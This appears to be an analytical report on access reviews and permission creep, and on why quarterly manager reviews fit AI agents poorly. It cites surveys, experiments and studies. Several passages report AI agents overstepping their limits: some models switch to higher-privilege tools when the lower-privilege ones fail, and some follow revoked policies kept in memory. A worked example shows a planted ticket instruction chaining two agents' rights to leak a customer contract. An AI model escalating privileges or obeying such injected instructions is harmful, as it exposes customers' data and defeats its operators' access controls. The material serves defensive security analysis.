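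It is unclear what these are percentages of. The first bank may have removed a tenth of all its access, or a tenth of its inappropriate access. If the experts' figure of 22.8% for inappropriate access applied to that bank, the second reading would mean a revocation rate of 2.3%. For the other bank, the rate could be 20% or 4.6%. Both banks had also just replaced a slow manual process, so the figures may reflect a one-off clean-up of access that had built up over many years. A company that has held quarterly reviews for years would have less to remove. SailPoint also had an incentive to pick customers with impressive results.

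Surveys produce high figures of another kind. Palo Alto Networks (2026), another security vendor, surveyed more than 2,900 cybersecurity decision-makers, and 96% reported that human identities had access far beyond what their roles required. The 96% is a share of respondents, not of entitlements or employees. A respondent whose company has a few dozen badly over-privileged administrators could truthfully give the same answer as one whose company has excess access throughout.

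### Whether agents lose access after a task

Nearly all the available figures for AI agents come from surveys of this kind. In October 2026, the identity security vendor Delinea published a survey in which 42% of IT and security leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, some organisations revoke permissions on a schedule or leave credentials active until an audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tools. Some agents therefore lose access mainly through periodic checks, but Delinea's figures do not show how many agents this applies to or how much access the checks remove.

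The 42% figure does not show that the other 58% of organisations remove everything an agent no longer needs. If the support agent runs all day under standing access, there is hardly ever a session end at which to remove anything. If the software instead withdraws all ten rights every evening and grants them again in the morning, the company could say that it removes access automatically, but the agent would still hold four excessive rights throughout the working day.

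Access removals may also take effect more slowly than the answers suggest. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can revoke an agent's credentials immediately but need more time to end its session. An agent that is already connected may be able to keep working until then.

The password management company 1Password asked a similar question in a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), 40% of the developers granted agents persistent access that remained active after the task. The closeness of this figure to Delinea's 42% is a coincidence, because Delinea's respondents described what their organisations were able to do, whereas the developers described what they did themselves. A developer may leave access open even when the company has a tool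 for closing it.

In an earlier Delinea survey, published in March 2026, 59% of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers relied on standing privileged access for AI agents and other non-human identities, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *As AI Agents Proliferate, Identity Security Gaps Persist, Report Finds*. This question was narrower than the questions behind the other two figures because "privileged" normally refers to powerful rights, such as those of an administrator. It was also broader because non-human identities include ordinary service accounts that have nothing to do with AI.

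Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that dormant agents also keep their credentials and their access to company systems. If a dormant agent appeared on the review list and the reviewer could see that it had been inactive for months, the decision would be easier than for the busy support agent.

### Rotating keys and revoking rights

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 about how organisations take control of agents. It ran the survey on behalf of Aembit, which sells access management for software and AI agents. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that 49% disabled identities or revoked tokens, 42% shut down the computing environment an agent ran in, and 33% removed or modified access policies in real time.

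Most of these measures are too imprecise to correct permission creep. If the support agent's company disabled its service account, the agent would lose the six rights it needs along with the four excessive ones. Changing the access policy is the only one of the three measures that could directly remove the agent's right to export contacts while still letting it answer tickets. It is the measure most like a removal in an access review, and also the least common. The percentages do not show how often companies changed a policy, since a company that did so once could give the same answer as one that does so every day.

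Several surveys also asked about rotation, which means replacing an old password or key with a new one. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 33% of respondents did not know how often their organisation rotated agents' credentials. SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, found that 92% of organisations did not rotate non-human credentials every 90 days. Rotation can improve security, because a stolen key stops working once the company replaces it, but it does not reduce permission creep. The support agent could receive a new key every morning and still have access to the contracts folder, because the entitlement belongs to the account behind the key.

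### What the answers can and cannot measure

It is hard to estimate what share of agents' access is excessive from surveys that ask whether agents have too much. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 74% of respondents said that agents often receive more access than they need. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 57% of the respondents also had moderate or high confidence that their own organisations' agents had appropriately scoped access. If everyone answered both questions, at least 31% must have expressed both views. They may have thought that over-privileged agents were mainly a problem at other companies, or they may have counted some excess as appropriate. Either way, the 74% would not measure the excess at their own companies.

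1Password's survey came closer to measuring amounts. At about four in ten organisations, agents accessed data they weren't approved to use, and across the survey they accessed roughly twice as much data as anyone had approved. That suggests half of the data lacked approval, but it doesn't show how much of the data the agents needed. The support agent has an excess share of 40% because it does not need four of its ten rights, even though an administrator approved all ten. An agent could also need data that nobody has approved.

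The respondents may not know the answers either. In Delinea's October survey, only 36% of the IT respondents said that when an AI system accessed sensitive data, they could always find out who had authorised it. Someone who cannot find out who authorised an agent's access will struggle to estimate how much of it is unnecessary. An IT leader can reasonably be expected to know whether the company has software that withdraws access at the end of a session, so the 42% is more credible than an estimate of excess access from the same respondents would be.

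Delinea, 1Password and Aembit all sell products that control access by people, programs or agents. This affects which questions they ask and which answers they publicise, though it does not make their figures false. Help Net Security gives neither the sample nor the question wording for Delinea's October survey. The sample of more than 2,000 belongs to the March survey, so it does not support the 42% figure. Even a large, carefully chosen sample would count organisations or employees rather than agents, so a company with one agent would influence the result as much as a company with 10,000.

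Nobody seems to have published a measured revocation rate for AI agents. Calculating one would require only the records that a review should produce anyway. Groll and colleagues obtained most of these records for employees.

Until somebody does this for agents, the employee figure is only an illustration. If reviewers removed 1.2% of agents' entitlements at each review, the support agent with ten rights would lose one right about every eight reviews. That would take about two years with quarterly reviews and eight years with annual ones, and the right it lost might not be one of the four it does not need.

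## Experiments on how reviewers decide

Experiments can help explain why reviewers remove so little access, because researchers can change one feature of the task at a time. Few researchers have run such experiments on access reviews, and the evidence comes mainly from two user studies and from trials of related security work.

### Five difficulties and a new interface

*To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) used interviews to identify five difficulties with access reviews: scale, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. Jaferian's *User-centered design of identity and access management systems* draws on interviews with 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49.

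Baumer and colleagues, whose ten experts confirmed the five difficulties, later described them in more detail. Scale means the large number of users, roles and permissions, which different systems also organise in different ways. They describe what Jaferian and his co-authors call technical complexity as a lack of knowledge. Reviewers may not be able to tell from a permission's name what it allows, and the people who could explain it may work in other departments.

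Frequent reviews are a problem because managers keep getting requests to review access, which is not their real job. Some companies hold quarterly reviews where annual ones would be enough, hoping not to fail for lack of participation. Reviewers also make mistakes because they make so many decisions by hand. Exceptions are another difficulty. For example, an employee covering for a colleague on leave may need access that looks wrong for their own job.

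The difficulties make each other worse. A manager who doesn't recognise one permission can ask the application's owner about it, but is unlikely to ask about most of a list of 84, the average in the campaign that Groll and colleagues studied.

Jaferian and his co-authors concluded that a reviewer has to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. They designed an interface called AuthzMap around this idea and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants (the thesis gives 430). AuthzMap made reviewing more efficient in five of seven tasks, but it made reviewers' decisions more accurate in only one task and less accurate in another.

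### The experiment with preselected answers

Baumer and colleagues tried to influence the decision itself with a nudge, the behavioural economics term for a design feature that steers people towards an option without ruling out the others. They discussed 13 kinds of nudge with their experts and chose to test defaults, where the software preselects an answer that the reviewer can change. Earlier research had found defaults among the most effective nudges, and the experts had strong hopes and fears about them.

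The experts expected defaults to reduce the workload but worried that reviewers would accept the preselected answer without thinking. Some doubted that this would count as a decision. Forcing reviewers to put in more effort also has problems. When one expert's company required a note for every entitlement, one user typed question marks into every field.

The 102 participants were students in Germany, mostly of business informatics and IT security. Each played the busy head of a fictional marketing department and received a one-page description of its three teams. The page gave enough information to work out every answer, though some took thought. For example, it said that the trainee had once been an intern in graphic design but now worked in social media. If he still had a Photoshop licence, that would be permission creep.

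Baumer and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups of 34. All participants reviewed the same 160 entitlements, 80 needed and 80 excessive. One group saw "accept" preselected for every entitlement, another saw "reject" preselected, and the third saw nothing preselected. The removal counts in the table were calculated from the published averages for total removals and balanced accuracy.

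| Average per participant | Nothing preselected | Accept preselected | Reject preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entitlements accepted | 57.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
| Excessive rights removed (of 80) | 60 | 59 | 64 |
| Needed rights removed (of 80) | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| Excess share after the review | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Balanced accuracy after the review | 91.9% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Time taken | 26 min | 19 min | 21 min |

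A perfect reviewer would have accepted exactly 50%. All three groups accepted more, but they still cut the excess share from 50% to between 21% and 23%. Of the 102 participants, 99 passed the test set by Baumer and colleagues, which also requires balanced accuracy to improve on its starting value of 87.2%.

The number of removals differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.039), meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if defaults had no effect. The measures of quality did not differ significantly, but with 34 people per group, the experiment had only a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. It could easily have missed a modest gain or loss in accuracy.

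Preselected answers also made the work less frustrating. On a scale from -3 to +3, participants rated their frustration at 0.5 with nothing preselected, -0.2 with accept preselected, and -0.6 with reject preselected.

### Why preselecting "reject" did not help

Participants who saw reject preselected removed about ten more rights than those who saw nothing preselected, and roughly half of the additional removals were mistakes. In the group without a preselection, about 60 of the 68 removals were correct. The default was the same for every right, so it gave no information about which ones were excessive. It seems to have swayed participants when they were unsure, and they were about as likely to be unsure about a needed right as about an excessive one.

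Baumer and colleagues suggest that people prefer to leave things as they are. Participants knew the rights already existed, so they leaned towards keeping them even when nothing was preselected. Preselecting "accept" favoured the same choice, so it changed little. Preselecting "reject" created a second status quo that favoured the opposite choice. This brought the acceptance rate closer to 50% but didn't make individual decisions more accurate.

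The paper's averages imply that participants with reject preselected removed more excessive rights than those with nothing preselected (64 against 60), although the paper states that they removed fewer. That statement appears to rest on the group's average share of kept rights that were excessive, 22.9%, which counts every participant equally, however few rights they kept. Results in this group also varied about twice as much as in the others. When all the rights each group kept are pooled, the excessive share is about 19% with reject preselected and 22% in each of the other groups. Preselecting reject led participants to remove some additional excessive rights, but slightly more additional needed ones.

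Preselecting reject would probably do more harm in a real company than in the experiment. If 22.8% of the company's entitlements are excessive, as the experts estimated, and preselecting reject shifts decisions by the same percentages as in the experiment, reviewers would remove about 13 more excessive entitlements and 50 more needed ones for every 1,000.

### What correct recommendations could achieve

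A default would be more useful if it differed between entitlements and was usually right. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the reviewers' decisions to simulate such a default. For a review in which every preselection was correct, they took the decisions on needed rights from the group with "accept" preselected and those on excessive rights from the group with "reject" preselected. They used the reverse combination for a review in which every preselection was wrong.

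| Average per simulated review | All preselections correct | All preselections wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive rights kept (of 80) | 16 | 21 |
| Needed rights removed (of 80) | 7 | 13 |
| Excess share after the review | 17.8% | 23.8% |
| Balanced accuracy after the review | 93.1% | 88.5% |

Correct advice would have improved participants' decisions, but they would still have kept a fifth of the excessive rights. Bad advice would not have ruined the review. Baumer and colleagues take this as evidence that reviewers make the final decision themselves, which weakens the experts' fear that reviewers would adopt advice without thinking.

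The simulation probably underestimates how far people would follow a real recommendation, though. Each participant saw the same answer preselected 160 times, so they had no reason to read it as a judgement about a particular access right. Software that recommends keeping some rights and removing others, with a reason for each, looks much more like advice.

Some participants kept the preselected answer for every item, including one who accepted everything and one who rejected everything. The six participants who finished in six minutes or less had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%, lower than the list's score before anyone reviewed it. Otherwise, the time participants took was not significantly related to the quality of their decisions.

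### Why the students removed so much more

Students with nothing preselected removed 42% of the entitlements, compared with 1.2% in the company campaign. The gap is partly because half of the students' list was excessive, but the students also removed about one in ten of the entitlements that were needed. At that error rate, they would have removed about 10% of a list with no excess, eight times the share that the company's reviewers removed.

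Managers may know better than the students what their staff need, and so wrongly remove fewer permissions. They also have more reason to avoid such mistakes. Baumer and colleagues point out that revoking access at work goes against the interests of a real person. If the revocation is a mistake, people notice quickly and the reviewer alone is responsible. Nobody notices a wrongful approval straight away, and everyone who approved the same right earlier shares the blame. The students were told that a missing permission could stop employees from working, but they had no real colleagues who could complain.

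The students also had a clear description of the department and a session of about 20 minutes, whereas managers often face cryptic names and a new list every few months. Even so, the students left a quarter of the excessive rights in place. Giving reviewers all the facts therefore does not ensure that they find all the excess. Low motivation may be part of the reason, since the only reward was a chance to win a €100 gift card.

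A reviewer of AI agents would have some of the students' advantages. The support agent would not feel distrusted or argue with its manager if it lost the right to export contacts. This advantage is smaller for an agent that uses an employee's credentials, because the employee may lose the access too.

Reviewers would still fear causing an outage. If a reviewer mistakenly removed the agent's right to read orders and refunds stopped the next morning, the company could easily find out who was responsible. If the reviewer let the agent keep its access to the contracts folder, probably nothing would happen that day or that year.

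Someone at the company could write a clear page about the support agent's tasks, like the one about the marketing department, but it would help only if that person updated it when the contracts trial ended. It is unknown whether the share of rights that are excessive is as large for real agents as it was on the students' list.

### Software that recommends decisions

Several vendors sell software that recommends decisions to reviewers. In Microsoft's ordinary review portal, reviewers can approve or deny access themselves or accept the system's recommendations. Oleria's *Access reviews are broken, but they don’t have to stay that way* describes a product that bases its recommendations on users' activity, their peers' access, and changes of role or department in personnel records.

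Microsoft offered a public preview of its Access Review Agent, an assistant that guides reviewers through their decisions in a Teams chat. In its announcement, Microsoft argued that long lists with little context lead to "rubber-stamping and missed risks", and that the assistant would show reviewers where they needed to act.

The language model in this product does not choose the recommendation. According to Microsoft's documentation, a fixed scoring rule produces "approve" or "deny" from a set of signals. The language model then turns the signals into a short justification and answers the reviewer's questions. The reviewer makes the final decision. The signals are:

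- whether the user has signed in
- whether the account is enabled
- whether the user's employment has ended
- whether the company has processed a job change for the user in the past 30 days
- whether the user has little in common with others who have the same access
- what reviewers decided in earlier rounds
- for bundles of access, who requested and approved them.

Most of these signals describe a person's employment or the account as a whole. They should work well for people who have left, whom GitLab already finds by comparing lists. They would be much less useful for the support agent, which signs in every day, has no employment record and may have no peers. The signal from earlier rounds could even do harm, because if a manager approved the contracts folder last quarter without reading the entry, that approval might count as a reason to keep the access this quarter. The documentation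 doesn't give the weights, so the strength of this effect is unclear.

The preview could handle at most 35 decisions per review. The company campaign with 71,464 entitlements would have had to be split into more than 2,000 reviews, so reviewers could not use the assistant on the long lists where they most need help. The assistant also did not cover the roles that grant administrator rights in Microsoft's identity system. Microsoft decided against a general release and scheduled the preview's removal for 27 March 2026. It cited customer feedback without describing it, and said it would apply what it had learned to its standard access reviews.

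Microsoft's documentation gives no figures on whether the assistant changed how many rights reviewers revoked or how often their decisions were correct. There seems to be no published trial of any such tool in access reviews. Accuracy would also be hard to measure. Kern knows of no research outside his own dissertation on how to judge afterwards whether review decisions were correct.

### Evidence from related security work

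Microsoft has run randomised trials of assistants for other tasks. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) gave 162 identity administrators tasks such as finding gaps in the policies that set conditions for signing in. Those with an AI agent were 48% more accurate, and took 43% less time at the same accuracy. This shows that an assistant can help specialists with identity management, but the participants were not deciding whether hundreds of individual rights were still necessary.

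A trial of phishing reports is closer to an access review, because participants made a yes-or-no decision on each item in a long list of mostly harmless ones. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts each classified 25 reported e-mails as malicious or non-malicious. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and its reasons, while a control group of 52 had no agent. A third group received the e-mails in the agent's order but did not know that an agent was involved.

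The agent had made no mistakes on the original e-mails, so Bono invented two mistakes for each analyst's list. One was a "not malicious" verdict on a malicious e-mail, with a plausible but false justification, and the other was a "malicious" verdict on a harmless e-mail. Bono had told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

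| Analysts' decisions | With the agent's verdict | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a malicious e-mail that the agent also recognised | 88% | 82% |
| Recognised a harmless e-mail that the agent also recognised | 86% | 65% |
| Missed a malicious e-mail that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly called a harmless e-mail malicious, as the agent did | 54% | 48% |

Only the differences in the two middle rows were statistically significant. Analysts trusted a "harmless" verdict whether it was right or wrong, so they raised far fewer false alarms but were almost three times as likely to miss the planted threat. Each analyst saw only one such e-mail, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts with the agent and about nine of 52 without it. "Malicious" verdicts had no clear effect, and Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp them.

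In an access review, a recommendation to keep a right corresponds to a "harmless" verdict. If reviewers behaved like the analysts, such recommendations would lead them to remove fewer needed rights and miss more excessive ones. Removing fewer needed rights would help little in practice, because reviewers at work remove so few rights of any kind. Any large improvement would have to come from recommendations to remove access, and the evidence that people act on these is weak. The analysts recognised slightly more malicious e-mails with a correct verdict than without one, but the difference could be due to chance. In Baumer and colleagues' experiment, preselecting the correct answer for excessive rights raised the number removed from 60 to 64 out of 80.

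The analysts may have been more careful than managers would be. They earned four points for identifying a malicious e-mail and only one for identifying a harmless one, which gave them a reason to question the agent's reassurance. Managers get no comparable reward for finding an excessive right.

Recommendation software can still save reviewers a lot of time, especially if it shortens the list. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute, but 83% of that gain came from assuming that they would skip every e-mail the agent labeled harmless. Bono recommends skipping those e-mails, since analysts mostly agreed with the labels. In access reviews, managers would then look only at the rights the software flags as suspicious.

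This makes sense if the software rarely overlooks excess, but nobody has shown that to be true for agents. The signals in Microsoft's assistant would probably have put all four of the support agent's excessive rights on the list that nobody reads. The company would also have to account to an auditor for who had reviewed them. Baumer and colleagues note that when overloaded reviewers adopt defaults, part of the responsibility moves to whoever designed the defaults.

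A company could test its reviewers with Bono's method. It could add a few harmless entitlements that nobody needs, have the software recommend keeping some of them, and count how many the reviewers remove. If reviewers removed the entitlements that had no recommendation but approved those that had one, the company would know that they were following the software instead of checking the access.

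## Why quarterly reviews by managers fit agents poorly

The campaign records and the experiments all concern people's access. Whether a manager's review would also work for an agent depends on the assumptions behind it. Oracle, which sells access review software, describes the test as whether privileges are "still required and align with the current job at work". A manager can apply that test only if they know what the job is, and a quarterly timetable makes sense only if little goes wrong between reviews. The table compares five assumptions for a typical employee and for the support agent.

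| The review assumes that | Employee | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| the reviewer knows the holder's job | The manager assigns the work | The manager may never have read its instructions |
| the job changes slowly | The job often stays the same for many reviews | Its needs changed five times in its first year |
| a change of role or a departure prompts removal | The personnel system records both | No personnel record changed when the contracts trial ended |
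| unused rights mostly stay unused | People forget old access or have no reason to try it | The model may try any tool that looks useful |
| rights can be judged one by one | Mostly true, apart from some forbidden combinations | A planted instruction can link several rights in seconds |

### Who knows what the agent does

SC Media's *Where Programs Fail*, a trade editorial, argues that managers end up reviewing agent permissions they neither requested nor understand. Business staff often lack the technical background to judge whether the access is appropriate, while security staff can see how broad it is but not whether the business needs it. The editorial offers no data, but the support agent has this problem. The head of support knows that the contracts trial is over, and an administrator knows that the refund role includes the right to export contacts, but neither could identify all four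 excessive rights alone.

An agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every task, is a kind of job description. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 51.5% of the deployed agents in its sample had prompts of fewer than 500 tokens, which is less than a page of text and would take a manager a couple of minutes to read. But 12.1% had prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, or roughly 15 pages, and interviews suggested that long prompts often grow as teams add safeguards, exceptions and policies.

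Even a short prompt describes the work rather than the access it requires. The head of support would not learn from an instruction to refund customers whose parcels never arrived that the refund role can also change e-mail addresses.

### How quickly the job changes

An agent's reach can widen while its list of permissions stays the same. New tools can cause this, and *The Rise Of AI Agents Is Breaking Access Governance*, an opinion piece in Security Today, points out that a new model or a change in the surrounding software can too. A reviewer who compares this quarter's list with the last one would see no difference.

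The best evidence on the speed of change concerns tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a set of tools, and anyone can publish one in a public registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. The study also found that 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days.

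These figures probably overstate how much change a company would notice. The servers that changed make up only 21% of the registry, and the most common change was a rewritten description. Changes on the first day may often be corrections to a new entry. The median server had one star on the code-sharing site GitHub, so many may have hardly any users. However, the registry does not record the definitions of individual tools, so Kraishan could not count changes in what the tools do.

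*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) tested remotely hosted MCP servers every week for about as long as the interval between quarterly reviews, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. It also compared versions of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1% by the latest version. When a tool disappears, the agent may well keep the permission that the tool relied on.

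A company can slow changes in its tools' behaviour by choosing the tools carefully. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a test of 59 tools from servers that the researchers had screened for reputation and downloads and fixed at exact versions. After 24 hours, only four tools behaved differently, and three of those belonged to a weather server whose readings change anyway. However, the test lasted only a day, much less than the three months between quarterly reviews. When the researchers reinstalled four servers at the same recorded versions, three more tools behaved differently.

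Evidence on how often agents' instructions change is mixed. A study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, cited in *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), found that 2,303 instruction and context files grew through frequent small additions. But *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that most such files had few changes and a single maintainer. Both studies looked at files in code repositories, so their findings may not apply to a support agent. Some agents probably do keep the same job for a whole quarter, but the review timetable is the same for agents whose jobs change sooner.

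### When the work ends

GitLab compares accounts with personnel records to find people who have left. This check cannot show when an agent's work has ended, because an agent has no personnel record. The company that uses the support agent has to exempt the agent's account from the check, or the agent would lose its access on the first day.

SC Media gives the example of an agent deployed for a three-month data migration. If the company removes access only when an employee leaves, the agent can keep its access to the database indefinitely. An agent's access should end when a project finishes or a system is retired, but the people who know about these events may have no reason to tell whoever manages the agent's account.

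A manager's departure can even make the problem worse. If the head of support resigns, her successor inherits the agent's list of permissions without knowing why they were granted.

### Unused rights that become useful

Quarterly reviews are easier to justify if unneeded permissions go unused between reviews. An employee who moved from finance to marketing may never open the payroll system again, even if they still have access. But an AI agent chooses its tools separately for each task, and it may use an old permission if that seems like a convenient way to finish.

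In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested models in 544 scenarios, and many models chose unnecessarily powerful tools. Each scenario offered three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete the task. The researchers made calls to the lower-privilege tools fail with temporary problems such as connection errors, and gave the model up to five turns. A careful agent would have tried again or switched to another lower-privilege tool.

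Failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool and in another 35 after trying two. Similarly, if the order database timed out, the support agent might look for a customer's details in the old ticket system, which it doesn't need to open.

In the simulation, Qwen3-8B, a small model, used excessive privileges in 64.9% of scenarios, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. If the simulation reflects real use, a company that chose one of those three would have less reason to worry about idle rights. But if it later switched to a cheaper model, the same ten rights could become riskier without any change that a reviewer could see.

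### How long a needless right survives

The cost of waiting for the next review can be estimated with a simple formula. Suppose that an unneeded grant arises at a random time, reviews take place every T years, and each review catches it with probability p. On average, the first review comes after half an interval. It takes 1/p reviews on average to catch the grant, so there are 1/p − 1 further intervals after the first review:

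expected life = T/2 + (1/p − 1) × T

For quarterly reviews, T is 0.25 years. Groll and colleagues' campaign revoked 1.2% of entitlements, while the experts judged 22.8% to be excess. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a p of 5.3%, at which a needless grant would last about 4.6 years on average. Counting the campaign's undecided entitlements as removals raises the revocation rate to 6.1% and p to 26.8%, and shortens the average life to about ten months.

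The table illustrates how a grant's expected life depends on the review interval and on p. It is not a forecast for agents, because both values of p rest on mismatched figures about employees' access, and the formula assumes that every grant has the same chance of removal at every review and that only reviews remove grants.

| Interval between reviews | p = 5.3% | p = 26.8% | p = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
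| One year | 18.5 years | 3.2 years | 6 months |
| Three months | 4.6 years | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| One month | 18 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |
| One week | 4 months | 3 weeks | 3–4 days |

If p stayed the same, monthly reviews would cut the expected life of a needless grant to a third of what it is with quarterly reviews, but reviewers would be no better at spotting excess. At p = 5.3%, they would still look at a needless grant 19 times on average before removing it. The average reviewer in the campaign had 84 entitlements to decide on, so switching to monthly reviews would increase the workload from 336 decisions a year to about 1,000.

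More frequent reviews could also make p fall. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents tended to approve more of it over time, with less scrutiny. Among 241 reviewers of code from GitHub's Copilot agent, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. Some of this could reflect justified trust, although an analysis of reviewers' comments pointed more towards habituation. Access reviewers may react differently, but p would only have to fall from 5.3% to 1.8% for monthly reviews to leave a needless grant in place as long as quarterly ones do now.

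The formula may be too optimistic about repeated reviews, because it treats each one as an independent chance to remove a needless permission. A manager who approved an unfamiliar permission in March will probably approve it again in June if the list contains no new information. Reviewers would then remove some needless permissions at the first review, but p would be zero for the rest, so reviewing more often would not remove them.

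Review frequency matters more when reviewers are good at finding excess permissions. Even if they caught everything, a right that an agent needed for one afternoon would remain for about six weeks on average under quarterly reviews. In Biometric Update's *AI agents expose limits of traditional identity governance*, Christopher Williams of the identity software vendor RSA calls this kind of ageing "audit decay". Some agents don't exist long enough to appear on the quarterly review list. An agent that runs for three weeks and starts at a random time has only a 23% chance of existing when the company exports the list.

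### Harmless permissions that combine

Even a better reviewer on a faster timetable could miss risks that come from a combination of rights, because the list shows each right separately. The support agent needs to read customer records and reply to tickets, so a reviewer should approve both rights. Together they allow an attacker to open a ticket with a planted instruction and receive another customer's details in the reply. *ChainCaps* (2026) calls this "permission laundering", because restricted information reaches a forbidden destination through a series of permitted calls. Removing either right would stop the agent from doing its job. The company would have to limit the first right to the records of the customer who wrote the ticket, but a reviewer who can only choose "keep" or "remove" cannot make that change.

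It is also impractical for a reviewer to consider every combination of rights. The support agent's ten rights form 45 pairs, and a list of 84 rights forms 3,486. Companies ban some combinations for employees, such as creating a supplier and approving payments to it, under a principle called separation of duties. These bans work best when one identity holds both rights and somebody has foreseen the danger.

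In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) identifies two properties that make agents harder to review. One is gatekeeping, where an agent can approve access for others without having that access itself. The other is composition, where an agent's reach depends on what other agents can do and whether it can influence them.

The two can work together. Suppose a review has finally removed the support agent's access to the contracts folder, and the company has introduced an access agent that approves requests for temporary access but cannot open any customer data. An attacker then sends the support agent a ticket claiming that a billing dispute cannot be settled without another customer's contract.

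| Step | Right used | Why a reviewer would keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The support agent reads the ticket | Read tickets | This is its main job |
| It requests access to the contracts folder and repeats the attacker's reason | File access requests | It occasionally needs temporary access |
| The access agent approves the request | Approve requests | This is its only job |
| The support agent reads the contract | Temporary access to the folder | The right expires before the next review |
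| It quotes the contract in its reply to the attacker | Reply to tickets | This is its main job |

The support agent's reviewer would see an accurate list showing no access to contracts, and the access agent's reviewer would see an equally accurate list showing no access to customer data. The chain depends on the access agent accepting a bad reason, which is plausible. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that agents operating mobile phones systematically granted unnecessary permissions in ordinary pop-up windows, even without an attack, although models differed considerably. An access agent with strict written rules might do better.

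Parisel proposes a way to search for such chains by computer. His method first measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation:

distance = sensitivity factor × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as zero. The sensitivity factor ranges from 1 to 2. In his fictional company, Finance and Engineering belong to Operations, which has a depth of 1. With a sensitivity factor of 1.75, the distance between a resource in Finance and one in Engineering is therefore 1.75 × 1/8 ≈ 0.219.

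The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if their rights span at least a chosen distance and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can communicate directly. It raises an alarm when an agent can influence another that has approval power. In Parisel's example, a requesting agent writes evidence that a deciding agent reads, and the decision opens a resource to the requesting agent. Each agent's reach is 0.219, below the individual limit of 0.5, so both would pass if checked separately. The method flags them as a pair because the requesting agent can influence a decision about its own access. The support agent and the access agent have the same relationship.

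The result depends heavily on the threshold. Parisel sets it at 0.219, and at 0.22 the suspicious pair would disappear from the graph. The method also needs an accurate map of resources and approval powers, which many companies may not have. It ignores timing and counts everything a reachable agent can do, so it may flag chains that could never happen. Parisel presents it as a screening tool and does not claim that a flagged chain has caused harm. His example still shows that correct reviews of two individual agents can miss a risk that arises from the two agents together.

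### Where agents are easier to review

Agents are easier to review than employees in some ways. Software can log every tool call an agent makes, and the agent's instructions exist as text. If the company keeps old versions of those instructions, a reviewer can see exactly what has changed since the last review. If one person maintains the instructions, the reviewer also knows whom to ask about them.

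The most useful advantage may be that a company can test the removal of an access right before making it. It could copy last month's tickets into a test environment and have the agent work through them again without the right to export contacts. If the agent handles the tickets as well as before, the reviewer has evidence that the right is unnecessary. This should ease a manager's fear of causing an outage.

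A test on last month's tickets may miss a task that comes up once a year, and a model may handle the same ticket differently on a second attempt. Liu and colleagues found that broken dependencies often stopped old versions of MCP servers from running, so a failed test might have nothing to do with the missing right. The company should run the same tickets with the right in place for comparison. It should also check which tools the agent used. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that an agent whose usual tool fails may switch to a more powerful one. The test would then appear successful even though the agent relied on access it should not have.

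An agent's memory may also still contain a permission after the company removes it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested whether agents would follow policies that had been revoked but remained in memory. On two vulnerable memory systems, with no relevant rule in the prompt, they did so in 468 of 540 runs. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent could retrieve them reduced this to zero. If the company takes away the support agent's right to issue refunds, the remembered policy does no harm, because any refund call fails. But if the company only lowers the limit above which a refund needs approval, and the agent itself applies that limit, the company also has to update the agent's memory.

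### What a manager can still decide

A manager is poorly placed to review an agent's permissions line by line, but can answer questions about its work. If someone asked the head of support whether the agent still answered questions about contracts or used the old ticket system, she could say no to both. Those answers would identify two of the four excessive rights. Finding the e-mail and export rights would still require someone who knows what the refund role contains, and finding the chain involving the access agent would require someone who can see both agents.

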